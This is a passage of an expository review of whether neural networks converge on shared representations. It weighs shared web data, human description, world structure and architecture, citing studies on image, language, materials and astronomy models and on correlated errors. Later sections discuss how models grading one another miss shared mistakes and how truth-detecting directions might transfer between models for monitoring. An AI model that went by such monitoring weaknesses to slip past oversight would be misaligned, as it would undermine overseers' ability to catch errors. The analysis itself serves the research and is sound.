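How much shared web pages matter depends on the image model. CLIP receives the photograph and its caption together, so it can learn directly from the words. A network trained on ImageNet's labels learns categories that people have already named. DINOv2 receives only the photograph, so it can't learn which words go with it. A shared page can affect only which pictures DINOv2 trains on and how often.

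That indirect effect could be large, since web authors reuse pictures and phrases. In the Wikipedia collection that Koepke and colleagues used, 24.6% of the pictures had more than one caption before they removed duplicates, and 7.1% of the captions went with more than one picture. The most common captions were "coat of arms" (2,716 times) and "Town hall" (2,361). Wikipedia has many articles about towns, and its editors tend to illustrate them in the same way. An image model and a language model trained on this material would both encounter coats of arms far more often than most people do.

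People's choices about what to record can shape image and text datasets in similar ways, even when the datasets share no web pages. People photograph birthday cakes with candles and write about them too, but they rarely photograph or describe the inside of a drainpipe. The object a photographer puts in the middle of the frame is usually the one a caption would name. Two networks trained on such data will both get a lot of practice at distinguishing the things that interest people. This shared-description explanation predicts that the networks will agree on broad, familiar categories.

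People's choices about what to photograph and write about can't explain all of the agreement, though. A photographer decides whether to photograph a wolf but not what shape its muzzle is. DINOv2 presumably places wolves near dogs because they look alike, which is also one reason people write about them in similar ways. Some of the agreement must therefore come from how things are in the world, but it is uncertain how much would remain if people had not chosen the pictures and the topics.

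The weak agreement on fine details counts against the strongest form of the platonic hypothesis, in which all the distances match. But it doesn't show whether the broad agreement came from the world, shared pages or human selection, because captions that omit details would weaken fine agreement in all three cases.

### Comparing directions between items

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* defends convergence with a different measure. Shang, Tang and colleagues argue that two maps of a city can use different coordinates and still give the same direction from the station to the museum. They therefore compare directions between items instead of neighbours. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are two models' vectors for item *i*, the score is

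cosine of the angle between (*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ) and (*b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ).

The score is 1 if both models have the same direction from item *j* to item *i*, and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. Before comparing the models, the researchers reduced each vector to 500 numbers and rescaled each model's vectors to vary equally in every direction. They then fitted a rotation on 10,000 matched items and tested it on 10,000 others. The study covers 25 image models and 19 language models.

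| Models compared | Pictures and captions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Two image models | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| An image model and a language model | 0.31 | 0.49 |

A concept here is an average over many examples, such as all the pictures in one ImageNet category. Averaging removes differences in pose, background and wording, which probably explains why concepts match better than single pictures. Scores of 0.31 and 0.49 between an image model and a language model correspond to angles of about 72 and 61 degrees. Unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart, so the agreement is clear but far from complete.

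CLIP isn't responsible for it. A DINO model had a score of 0.306 with Llama 3, almost the same as CLIP's 0.311.

Shang and colleagues emphasise that directions match better than the items' positions, which scored only 0.19 for pictures and captions. Part of this difference arises because they added each model's average vector back in before comparing positions, and two models' averages can differ for reasons unrelated to any particular item. The average doesn't affect directions because it cancels out when one vector is subtracted from another.

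Their result is also compatible with Koepke and colleagues' findings. Two random pictures usually show very different things, so the score mostly tests directions such as from a dog to a building, rather than from one dog to a similar dog. Agreement between image and language models was also higher (0.43) when the researchers kept only the 20 strongest directions of variation. They did not calculate neighbour scores or CKA, and left comparisons within a single category to future work.

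They acknowledge that their models' training data overlap. Most of the language models were trained on Common Crawl, GitHub, books and Wikipedia, and image models such as CLIP also share many web sources. But they give three reasons to think shared data are not the only cause of the similarity.

Image and language models train on different types of data, so few items in one training set can be direct copies of items in the other. This is a good argument against copied documents as the explanation for similar representations. But the similarity could still come from pictures and text that appeared on the same page, or from people choosing the same subjects for both.

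They also point to pairs of models with very different training sets. In one pair, a large CLIP model trained on captioned web pictures scored 0.38 with a smaller image model trained on ImageNet. But ImageNet also consists of web photographs that people selected, so this comparison can test the effect of using a different collection but not the effect of human selection.

Untrained networks scored near zero, so architecture alone probably doesn't explain the similarity. But we can't tell from this result whether the similarity comes from the world itself or from shared web data, because untrained networks haven't learned from either.

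Shang and colleagues write that current large models can't be trained on completely independent data, and that separating shared data from shared world structure "remains an open question".

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends the comparison from how models represent inputs to how those representations affect their outputs. For each word, it finds the vector that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word, and it does the same for each category in an image classifier. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly maps one model's vectors onto the other's.

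The study also took a word vector from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the representation of one region of a picture inside a model that processes both images and text. The second model then named a different object in that region only. This is stronger evidence of a usable match than a similarity score is, because the transferred vector changes what the model does. It doesn't identify the cause of the match, because the second model had learned from text as well as pictures, and even an image classifier's categories are words that people chose.

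## Testing systems that learned from something other than the web

People choose the photographs and write the captions that some models learn from. Models of atoms, proteins and galaxies can learn from physical calculations and measurements instead. If these models also develop similar representations, shared web data can't be the only cause of similarity between neural networks, though it could still be the main cause among language models.

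Similarities between models trained without web data could still have other explanations. Scientific models can have similar designs, and they can share databases the way language models share web pages.

### Nearly sixty models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models whose inputs describe matter in very different ways. Some take a molecule as a string of characters, such as CCO for ethanol. Others take the three-dimensional positions of atoms, a protein's amino acid sequence, or its folded structure. Most of the models that use atomic positions are interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one.

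The researchers ran 50,000 structures from each of five datasets through the models:

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| QM9 | Small organic molecules |
| OMol25 | Molecules of many kinds, including large and complex ones |
| OMat24 | Inorganic materials, many of them far from equilibrium |
| sAlex | Inorganic materials at equilibrium |
| RCSB | Measured structures of proteins and other large biological molecules |

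Their main score is a local form of CKA, which counts a pair of items only if one is among the other's 25 nearest neighbours in both models. They also used distance correlation, which compares all pairwise distances. The two scores largely agreed on which models were similar.

On QM9, models with the same type of input were the most similar. String models and atomic-position models were less similar to each other, but their scores still exceeded the highest that Huh and colleagues had found between image and language models. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the test items differ. Still, a plausible reason for the gap is that a caption leaves out most of a picture, while a string that lists a molecule's atoms and bonds leaves out little of its structure, because the molecules in QM9 are close to their lowest-energy shapes.

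Similarity also rose with performance. For materials, the researchers measured how accurately each model predicted the energies of 1,000 OMat24 structures, then compared its representations with those of the most accurate model, Meta's UMA Medium. The more accurate models were more similar to UMA Medium. This also held within model families. For example, larger EquiformerV2 models were more accurate and more similar to UMA Medium than smaller ones trained on the same data.

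However, UMA and many of the other models trained on OMat24. A model trained on OMat24 should predict OMat24 energies well, and if shared data makes models similar, it should also resemble UMA. The overall trend could therefore come from shared data rather than better knowledge of physics. The trend within families is better evidence because the training data stay the same, although larger models may just fit that data more closely.

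### The same overlap on a smaller scale

The study lists the training data of every model, so a reader can count how many of them share a source.

| Type of model | Number | Shared sources |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic positions | 34 | 30 used OMat24, MPtrj or both |
| Molecular strings | 4 | 3 used PubChem |
| Proteins | 11 | All used UniRef50, the Protein Data Bank or both |
| General language models | 9 | All used the internet |
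| Untrained baseline | 1 | None |

MPtrj contains calculations from the Materials Project, a public database of materials. The nine language-model entries come from three models, each tested with three prompts, so there are fewer than 59 separate models.

Databases with different names can still overlap. OMat24 extends the Alexandria database by shifting the positions of atoms, and sAlex is a subset of Alexandria. Five of the models trained on sAlex and MPtrj but not on OMat24, so some of their training materials may be closely related to materials in OMat24. The test structures are not independent of the training data either, because OMat24 and the Protein Data Bank (the source of the RCSB structures) supplied both.

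Edamadaka and colleagues find that training data strongly affects similarity. On OMat24 materials, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to an EquiformerV2 model trained on the same data than to an eSEN model trained on MPtrj. MACE-OFF, which trained on a separate collection of small molecules, predicted the energies of QM9 molecules accurately but had low similarity to the other accurate models. The researchers suggest that MACE-OFF learned a less general solution, but its different training data would explain the low similarity equally well. The exception also counts against the idea that accuracy alone makes models converge.

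Unlike web text, the quantum-mechanical calculations in these databases don't leave out information because readers would find it obvious. But people choose which materials to calculate, and both MPtrj and OMat24 use the same standard approximation, PBE. Two models trained on these databases could therefore be similar because they learned the same PBE errors as well as the same chemistry, much as two language models could be similar because they learned the same habits of description.

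Proteins allow a comparison between more distinct kinds of data. Protein sequence and structure models were nearly twice as similar as the best pairs of string and atomic-position models on small molecules. A protein's sequence largely determines how it folds, so the shared-world explanation predicts that these models will be similar. The clearest evidence comes from pairing ESM2, which trained only on sequences, with ProteinMPNN, which trained only on structures. ESM3 and ProstT5 are less informative because they trained on both, and the study counts each as both a sequence model and a structure model.

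Surprisingly, language models given molecular strings were about as similar to the atomic-position models as the specialised string models were. Web pages and atomic-force calculations have few documents in common, so shared training data is an unlikely cause. But similar molecules often have similar strings, and even an untrained language model may give similar strings similar representations. The study's only untrained baseline takes atomic positions rather than strings, so it can't rule this out.

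### Models that agree without knowing much

The results change for inputs far from the training data. Most of the atomic-position models had trained on inorganic materials, so the large molecules in OMol25 were unfamiliar to them. The researchers compared the models using information imbalance, which is approximately

2 × (average rank in model B of each item's nearest neighbour in model A) / number of items.

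With 1,000 items, an average rank of 10 gives a score of 0.02, so items that are nearest neighbours in A are also close together in B. A random order gives an average rank of about 500 and a score of about 1.

On familiar materials, the weaker models had high scores, so each organised the materials in its own way. On OMol25, nearly all pairs had low scores in both directions, although the models predicted energies poorly. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto similar representations that lack important chemical information. On this dataset, the models grouped by architecture instead of by training data, as the shared-design explanation predicts. Distance correlation was also higher on OMol25 than on familiar materials, but the local form of CKA was lower.

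So models can be similar because they miss the same things. A reader who saw only the overall similarity on OMol25 might mistake this for convergence on the structure of matter. Measuring the models' accuracy on the same test items helps to tell the two apart.

### Seven models of atomic forces

Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, studied seven interatomic potentials at Imperial College London. They compared the models' representations of 282,847 atoms in 27,136 materials. The models' vectors have different lengths, so the researchers first chose 100 varied atoms as anchors. They then described every atom by its similarity to the anchors:

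new vector for atom *i* = [cos(*e*ᵢ, *a*₁), cos(*e*ᵢ, *a*₂), …, cos(*e*ᵢ, *a*₁₀₀)],

where *e*ᵢ is a model's vector for the atom, *a*₁ to *a*₁₀₀ are its vectors for the anchors, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Because every model uses the same anchor atoms, the new vectors can be compared directly.

All seven models grouped related elements together, such as fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. A version of one model with random weights showed no such chemical structure, so the grouping came from training.

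In *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, the university's account of the work's 2026 publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kakar writes that this organisation appears "regardless of architecture or training data". But three of the seven models trained on MPtrj and the other four on OMat24, so nine of the 21 possible pairs had the same training data. The other 12 pairs are more informative, although both datasets consist of PBE calculations on inorganic materials.

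The models agreed much better on overall structure than on close neighbours. Three versions of the MACE model had Procrustes similarities above 0.86, but no pair of models had a neighbour score above 0.38. This score is the number of neighbours that two models' lists share, divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists, so 0.38 means that about 55% of each list is shared. The Orb models, which aren't designed to guarantee that rotating a material leaves its energy unchanged, shared almost no neighbours with the models that are.

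This is the opposite of the pattern Gröger and colleagues proposed in their Aristotelian hypothesis, but the neighbour scores may be misleading. Many atoms in a crystal are equivalent by symmetry, so tiny numerical differences can decide which ones count as nearest. The anchor method also gave lower neighbour scores than the original vectors did.

Such ties less easily explain why the models differ in how they represent two forms of titanium dioxide, which contain the same elements in different arrangements. Li and Walsh compared the direction from one form to the other in each model with the direction in the largest MACE model, and found cosine similarities between 0.14 and 0.47. For the overall representation of a more complex oxide, five of the six models scored between 0.79 and 0.87. The models therefore represented a material's composition much more similarly than the arrangement of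 its atoms.

Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical. Their study from the Swiss university EPFL, *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested whether one model's vectors could be calculated from another's. An error of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is roughly what a constant guess would give.

| Models compared | Error with one linear map | Error with a separate map for each neighbourhood |
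|---|---|---|
| Four models with different architectures and training data | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Four MACE models with different training data | 0.31 | 0.12 |

Squaring 0.66 gives about 0.44, so one linear map typically missed about 44% of the variation in another architecture's vectors. For the MACE models, the figure was about 10%. Chorna and colleagues conclude that each model represents chemistry in its own way. They point out that a model has to predict energies correctly, but that this requirement puts few limits on what else its vectors contain.

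The result supports the shared-design explanation more than Edamadaka and colleagues' findings do. But the four different models varied in both architecture and training data, so their larger errors can't be attributed to architecture alone. To separate the two, researchers would need to train several architectures on each of several databases that share no materials.

### Galaxies and models trained on photographs

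Astronomers measure the same objects in different ways. An image records a galaxy's shape and colours, while a spectrum records how much light it emits at each wavelength. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested eleven families of models on matched images from three surveys and on spectra from a fourth. The models had from about ten million to ten billion parameters and received no further training for the test.

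Most of them had learned from web images, however:

| Model families | Training data |
|---|---|
| ViT, ViT-MAE, ConvNeXt V2, I-JEPA | ImageNet photographs |
| V-JEPA 2 | ImageNet photographs and video |
| CLIP, DINOv3, LLaVA, PaliGemma | Collections that include internet data |
| AstroPT | Telescope images |
| Specformer | Galaxy spectra |

For most of the model families, the experiment therefore tests how models trained on web data represent unfamiliar objects. ImageNet has no galaxy category, so shared pictures of galaxies probably don't explain the similarity among models trained on it. But those models could still have learned the same ways of detecting shapes and colours from the photographs they share.

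To measure how much information about a galaxy each model's representation contained, the researchers trained linear predictors of three properties: the galaxy's redshift (how far its light has shifted towards the red, a guide to distance), its mass in stars, and how fast it forms new stars for its mass. They then used calibrated similarity scores to check whether the models that best predicted these properties also had the most similar representations.

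| Models compared | Correlation of neighbour score with physics performance | Trend in CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring sizes in one family | 0.68 to 0.72 | Not significant |
| Each model with all the others | 0.43 to 0.46 | Not significant |

Better models were more similar in which galaxies they placed close together, but not in the overall layout, which agrees with Gröger and colleagues. In an earlier version of the paper, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues had used only shared neighbours and interpreted their increase with model size as support for convergence. The later results narrow that conclusion. They also exclude DINOv3, whose neighbour scores moved in the predicted direction in only 9 of 27 comparisons, compared with 51 of 69 for the other models. Borrell and colleagues chose to exclude it after seeing the results, so the trend is less general than it appears in the table.

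AstroPT learned mainly from telescope images, yet it performed about as well as the general-purpose models of similar size and followed the same trend in similarity. That would be unlikely if the trend depended on training on web photographs.

The comparison between images and spectra provides better evidence for a shared world. Specformer was trained only on spectra, and image models that encoded more physics shared more neighbours with it. People did not choose how the galaxies look, and neither type of data contains captions. However, the colours in a telescope image are a coarse measurement of the same light that a spectrum records in detail, so a red galaxy is red in both. Borrell and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the two types of data share almost no low-level statistics. Agreement about colour would still reflect the world, but not necessarily a deep model of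 galaxies.

The effect was also small. If the scores are percentages, as they are elsewhere in the study, an increase of 0.1 in physics performance went with a gain of about 0.5 percentage points in shared neighbours between images and spectra. Between images from two telescopes, the gain was about 6 points. The telescope comparison is less relevant because the same network processed both sets of images, so it doesn't test whether separate networks learn similar representations.

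### Similar neighbours but different predictions

Some of the same researchers then tested whether this similarity is useful for science. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) examined every layer of 36 models. In all 139 combinations of a model and a pair of surveys, at least one layer shared more neighbours than expected by chance, even after correcting for the search across layers. Larger models did not show clearly greater similarity once the researchers accounted for model family and vector length.

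They then trained a linear predictor to estimate redshift from a model's representations of galaxy images from the ground-based HSC survey. They applied it unchanged to the same model's representations of James Webb Space Telescope images of the same galaxies, and repeated the test in the other direction. They measured success with R², calculated the same way as the fit in Koepke and colleagues' test of newer language models.

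The average R² was 0.50 within one survey, but across surveys R² was negative for all 31 models tested, with a median of −1.43. The cross-survey predictions were therefore worse than guessing the average, although every model had significantly similar neighbours in the two surveys.

This can happen because shared neighbours don't determine the direction in which redshift increases. Two city maps can agree on which buildings are close together even if one has north at the top and the other has east. Directions that say to go up the page to reach the station would then work on only one of the maps.

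A representation can contain the physical information even when R² is negative. Suppose three galaxies have redshifts of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the predictor gives 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The order and spacing are exactly right, but the squared errors add up to 3, against 0.5 for always guessing the average, so R² is 1 − 3/0.5, or −5. A constant shift between the two telescopes' representations could cause such an error, and a small correction would remove it. Duraphe and colleagues acknowledge that an adapter might make the predictors work across surveys. Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation between their language models before moving facts from one to another, a step that the astronomy test deliberately leaves out.

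The researchers also removed everything in the representations that a linear model could predict from brightness, colour and redshift. About 97% of the neighbour score remained. Most of the agreement between the two telescopes' images therefore doesn't depend on a linear encoding of these properties. It could reflect other facts about the galaxies, such as their shapes, or features of the images that astronomers have no use for.

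### Brains as learners without a web corpus

A human brain learns from seeing, hearing, moving and talking to other people rather than from Common Crawl, and its design differs greatly from a transformer's. Neither shared documents nor shared design therefore seems to explain similarity between brains and language models.

Caucheteux and King (2022) compared language models with the human brain in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*. They analysed the brain activity of 102 people who read 400 separate sentences. Each person spent about two hours being recorded with fMRI, which shows where activity occurs, and MEG, which shows when. They gave the same sentences to many language models and measured how well a linear map from each model's representations could predict the recorded activity. The match depended mainly on how well a model could predict words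 from their context, with better models generally matching the brain more closely.

The match between language models and human brains is a form of convergence with a learner that never trained on a web crawl. But the models learned from text written by people, whose brains are like the ones in the scanner. If people think of dogs and wolves as similar, their writing will reflect this, and a model trained to predict that writing will learn it. The model would then match the brain whether the grouping came from the animals themselves or from a human way of classifying them. The people scanned have also learned from language, including descriptions of things they have never seen.

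A mismatch could reveal more than a match. For example, a model trained on the terse corpus from the earlier example would lack the connection between bananas and yellow that any sighted reader's brain has, which would show what the descriptions had left out.

Animals that don't use language would provide a better comparison. If an image model trained without captions matched the visual system of a monkey, human writing could not be the direct cause. The training photographs would still need to come from a source people had not selected, such as head cameras on freely moving animals. Researchers would also have to check the match against shuffled recordings, as Murphy and colleagues did with people.

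## Deciding what follows from each explanation

Models of atoms can become similar without web data, but most of the models that people consult every day learned from it. Someone who puts the same question to three of these models gains little from the second and third answers if all three make the same mistake. Whether a different training corpus would prevent this depends on why the models make the mistake.

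### Shared mistakes as evidence

Models that approach the truth should increasingly give the same correct answers, but not necessarily the same wrong ones. Two well-informed models will both answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra. If both answer Sydney, they may have trained on the same mistaken page, or they may each have guessed Sydney because it is Australia's largest city. If both gave the same wrong date from a misprint, that would be better evidence of shared documents, because nothing about the world makes that date likely.

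*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two language models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

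Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, as did models with the same base architecture or similar sizes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 percentage points to this agreement and a shared architecture about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed.

None of these predictors measures shared training data directly. Models from one company probably share much of their data, but they also share training methods. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two. Training on similar web pages is unlikely to produce agreement that close on its own.

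Some of the agreement among accurate models could even come from correct answers. If a test's answer key is wrong on a question, two models that both answer it correctly will appear to make the same mistake. The fewer real mistakes a model makes, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that come from errors in the answer key.

Invented questions avoid this problem because they have no true answer. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), language models answered questions that other models had made up. On average, the 13 models chose the answer the inventing model had marked as correct 54% of the time. Facts about the world can't explain this, though the wording of the options may have given some answers away. The models also had more in common than pretraining on books, web text and code. The paper also lists their transformer design and similar training after pretraining.

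Two later studies attribute shared mistakes to web data more directly. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four models from different companies make similar errors about writing systems, and argues that web text is essentially the only thing they share, though the list in *Shared Imagination* suggests they share more. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that, in code written in the programming language Rust, 55% of the errors involving modules (named units of code) appeared in more than one model, compared with 25% of other errors. The paper suggests gaps in the training data as a reason, which is plausible. But programmers name modules in predictable ways, so two models could also invent the same name independently.

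### How hard questions create agreement

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two unrelated models each answer 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones correctly, so each scores 50% overall. If their mistakes were spread randomly across the test, both would be right or both wrong on 50% of the questions. The actual figure is 82%, because both models get most of the easy questions right and most of the hard ones wrong, which can happen even if they share no training data.

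Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, examined how much this matters on the same two leaderboards. (Monoculture here means that many systems agree more than independent systems would.) They estimated each item's difficulty from the models' answers, using

probability of a correct response = Φ(*a* × ability + *d*).

Ability is a property of the model. Each item has a parameter *d*, which is higher for easier items, and a parameter *a*, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the sum into a probability. Accounting for item difficulty substantially reduced the unexplained agreement, and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

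This correction may remove some of the agreement that shared data causes. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option also counts as difficult. If many web pages called Sydney Australia's capital, models trained on them would choose Sydney, and the correction would attribute their agreement to the item's difficulty, even though the shared data made the item difficult.

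The result also depends on which models are compared. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably share designs and data, the models appeared nearly independent because the method attributed everything they had in common to difficulty. Adding other companies' models revealed the similarity. On Hugging Face, whose models are more varied, some agreement remained that difficulty couldn't explain, and models grouped by developer and family rather than by the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the models on Helm are independent or so alike that the method can't detect their similarity.

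Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had concluded that difficulty was not an important cause. They compared 130 models using the score

(observed agreement − agreement expected from accuracy) / (1 − agreement expected from accuracy).

More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers dismissed difficulty as an explanation because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But comparing hard questions with easy ones doesn't remove the agreement that arises because a test contains both.

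The baseline matters for forecasts too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "Yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had since been settled. The error on each question is

predicted probability − outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". The correlations between the three models' errors were between 0.74 and 0.82, and they stayed about as high when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

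Two forecasters can have highly correlated errors on this measure without sharing a misconception, because both are compared with the same outcomes. Suppose half the questions turn out "Yes", and two forecasters who know nothing give unrelated answers that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors usually have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research that used different questions. A fairer test would compare the models' probabilities separately for questions that turned out "Yes" and "No".

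All three models overestimated the chance of "Yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and uncertain outcomes don't explain this shared bias. Spiro suggests overlapping web data, training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes of the models' agreement, but tested none of them, so the shared-data explanation is conjecture.

### Training on different corpora

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse mathematically when separate data would make models fail independently. Suppose a group makes up a share *p* of the population. A random sample of *n* people contains nobody from the group with probability

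(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a group makes up 0.1% of a population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no one from it. If three banks train lending models on the same sample and the group is missing from it, all three may reject the group's creditworthy members, because none of the models has any evidence about them. If each bank uses a separate random sample, the chance that the group is missing from all three is 0.37³, or about 5%.

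Training again with a new random seed can't add the people missing from the sample. It helps only if the sample contains the information and some training runs fail to pick it up. Even then, the gain can be small. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two models fine-tuned with different seeds from the same base model to judge answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models.

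The separate samples in Cohen and colleagues' analysis all come from the same population. If two web corpora lacked the same group because its members seldom write online, a third web corpus would lack it too, even if it shared no documents with the first two. The most useful remedy therefore depends on whether the gap comes from shared documents or from who writes online.

| Cause of the shared mistakes | What would make failures more independent |
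|---|---|
| Shared documents | Corpora with no copies or near-copies in common |
| Shared description | Text from people with other habits, or measurements instead of text |
| Shared world | More evidence about the difficult cases |
| Shared design | Different architectures or training methods |

In experiments by Li and colleagues, changing the source of the text mattered more than separating documents within a source, which suggests that removing duplicates alone would achieve little. But those experiments measured representations, and nobody has yet shown that the same holds for mistakes.

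Preference training is another possible cause. Developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to make the preferred one more likely. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this training on language-model agents that bet on which of two answers was true. It compared versions of the Tulu 3 models from before and after preference training. The correlation between agents' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the one with 70 billion.

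These correlations are between copies of the same model. Preference training may make a model's answers less varied, so that its copies agree more often, without making it agree more with another company's model. Across four model families, the correlation was 0.40, but Begin and colleagues did not measure how preference training changed that figure. Goel and colleagues found a steeper rise in shared mistakes among models trained to follow instructions. This is consistent with later training affecting how much different developers' models agree, but their study did not isolate that effect.

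### Using models to check one another

The value of a second opinion depends on how often the two models fail together. For *N* models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, Begin and colleagues use the formula

effective number of models = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent models, and ten models with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2. Adding more helps very little, because the effective number of independent models can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

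The problem is more serious when one model grades another. If both would give the same wrong answer, the grader will mark it as correct. If two models are both wrong on 20 of 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the average rate on Helm, the grader will approve 12 wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

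Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 models, without giving the graders the correct answers. Each grader gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled its own. The correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they accounted for the models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model was right only 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

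Choosing a grader from another company doesn't reliably avoid shared errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that Google's Gemma and a large Qwen model made errors that were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. A second stage of checking raised accuracy by 10 points where its errors differed most from the first model's, and by 3 points where they differed least. With only six combinations of models, this evidence is suggestive at best.

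Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but random guessing could produce a similar figure. If every question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

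Combining some models still helps. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tested five models on 500 everyday calculations, the correlations between models' successes ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, so the models failed on partly different problems. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose such models in advance. They measured how much better two models' replies to the same prompts compress together than separately, after correcting for length and the characters used. A small gain means that the replies are structured differently, even if they say similar things.

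Among 38 models, pairs with more distant replies shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. Differences in meaning didn't predict this once the researchers accounted for compression distance. Groups of five chosen for their distance gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou suspect that overlapping data, similar training and models learning from one another's output left little variety among the models they could choose, but they call this an intuition.

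Choosing a checker by its measured mistakes is therefore safer than choosing by brand or training corpus. A check that doesn't rely on a model, such as running the code or reading the original document, is useful whichever explanation is right.

### Carrying findings from one model to another

Shared mistakes don't show that models work alike inside, because models with similar outputs can have different representations. In the linear networks that Ziyin and Chuang analysed, infinitely many different internal representations gave the same output. Conversely, two models can represent Canberra and Sydney in the same way and still give different answers, because their last layers use the representation differently. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations might explain the correlated errors. To test this, researchers would have to measure representational similarity and error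 correlation in the same models, then change one of the two.

Which explanation is correct matters for interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. Researchers might find a direction in one model's representations that separates true statements from false ones, and want to use it to monitor another model. Under the shared-documents explanation, the direction should work best between models with overlapping training sets and less reliably on a model trained on private records. If shared design is the main cause, the direction could fail on a new architecture even if the training data is the same. For example, Fu and colleagues' LSTM did not learn a structure that a transformer learned from identical text.

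If the similarity comes from how people describe things, findings should carry over between models that learn from human text, but perhaps not to a model that learned mainly from sensor data. The shared-world explanation gives the most reason to expect findings to carry over, at least for things that both models have enough information about.

Even then, the direction may need adjustment, as Duraphe and colleagues found when they moved a redshift predictor between telescopes. A researcher could fit a rotation on ordinary sentences, as Zhou and colleagues did, apply it to the direction for truth, and then test it on statements not used in the fitting. The cut-off between true and false would probably need resetting too, since models' representations match more closely on neighbours than on distances. Finally, the researcher could change the second model's representation along that direction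 and check whether its answers change as expected.

### Scale, false statements and bias

Huh and colleagues suggest that if larger models converge on an accurate model of reality, they should make fewer false statements. They add that the training data must be a sufficiently complete and varied set of measurements. On the shared-world explanation, scale helps most where many independent observations support the truth. If many web pages repeat a falsehood, a larger model may just learn it more reliably.

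*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that ordinary pretraining leads to errors even if every training document is true. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could use to infer them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Making the network larger doesn't change how often a birthday appears. More data may repeat some birthdays, but it will also add new ones that appear only once.

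This limit doesn't apply to every system. A model that answers "I don't know" makes no false statement, and one that can look up the birthday doesn't have to remember it. Scale may therefore reduce errors without eliminating them. The remaining errors may be harder to catch by comparing models, since more accurate models agree more often when they're wrong.

Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reproduce the biases in their data without exaggerating them. Suppose 60% of a country's engineers are men, but 70% of the engineers described on its websites are. A small model might describe engineers as men 90% of the time. A larger model that fits the websites better would approach 70%. To get to 60%, developers would need data from outside those websites, such as employment records, or would have to correct the model afterwards.

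Some evidence suggests that forecasting models have inherited human biases. Spiro found that the models tended to be most biased on the same subjects as Metaculus forecasters had been before ChatGPT appeared, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation is based on only five subject categories, so it could easily be due to chance.

### The privacy of stored vectors

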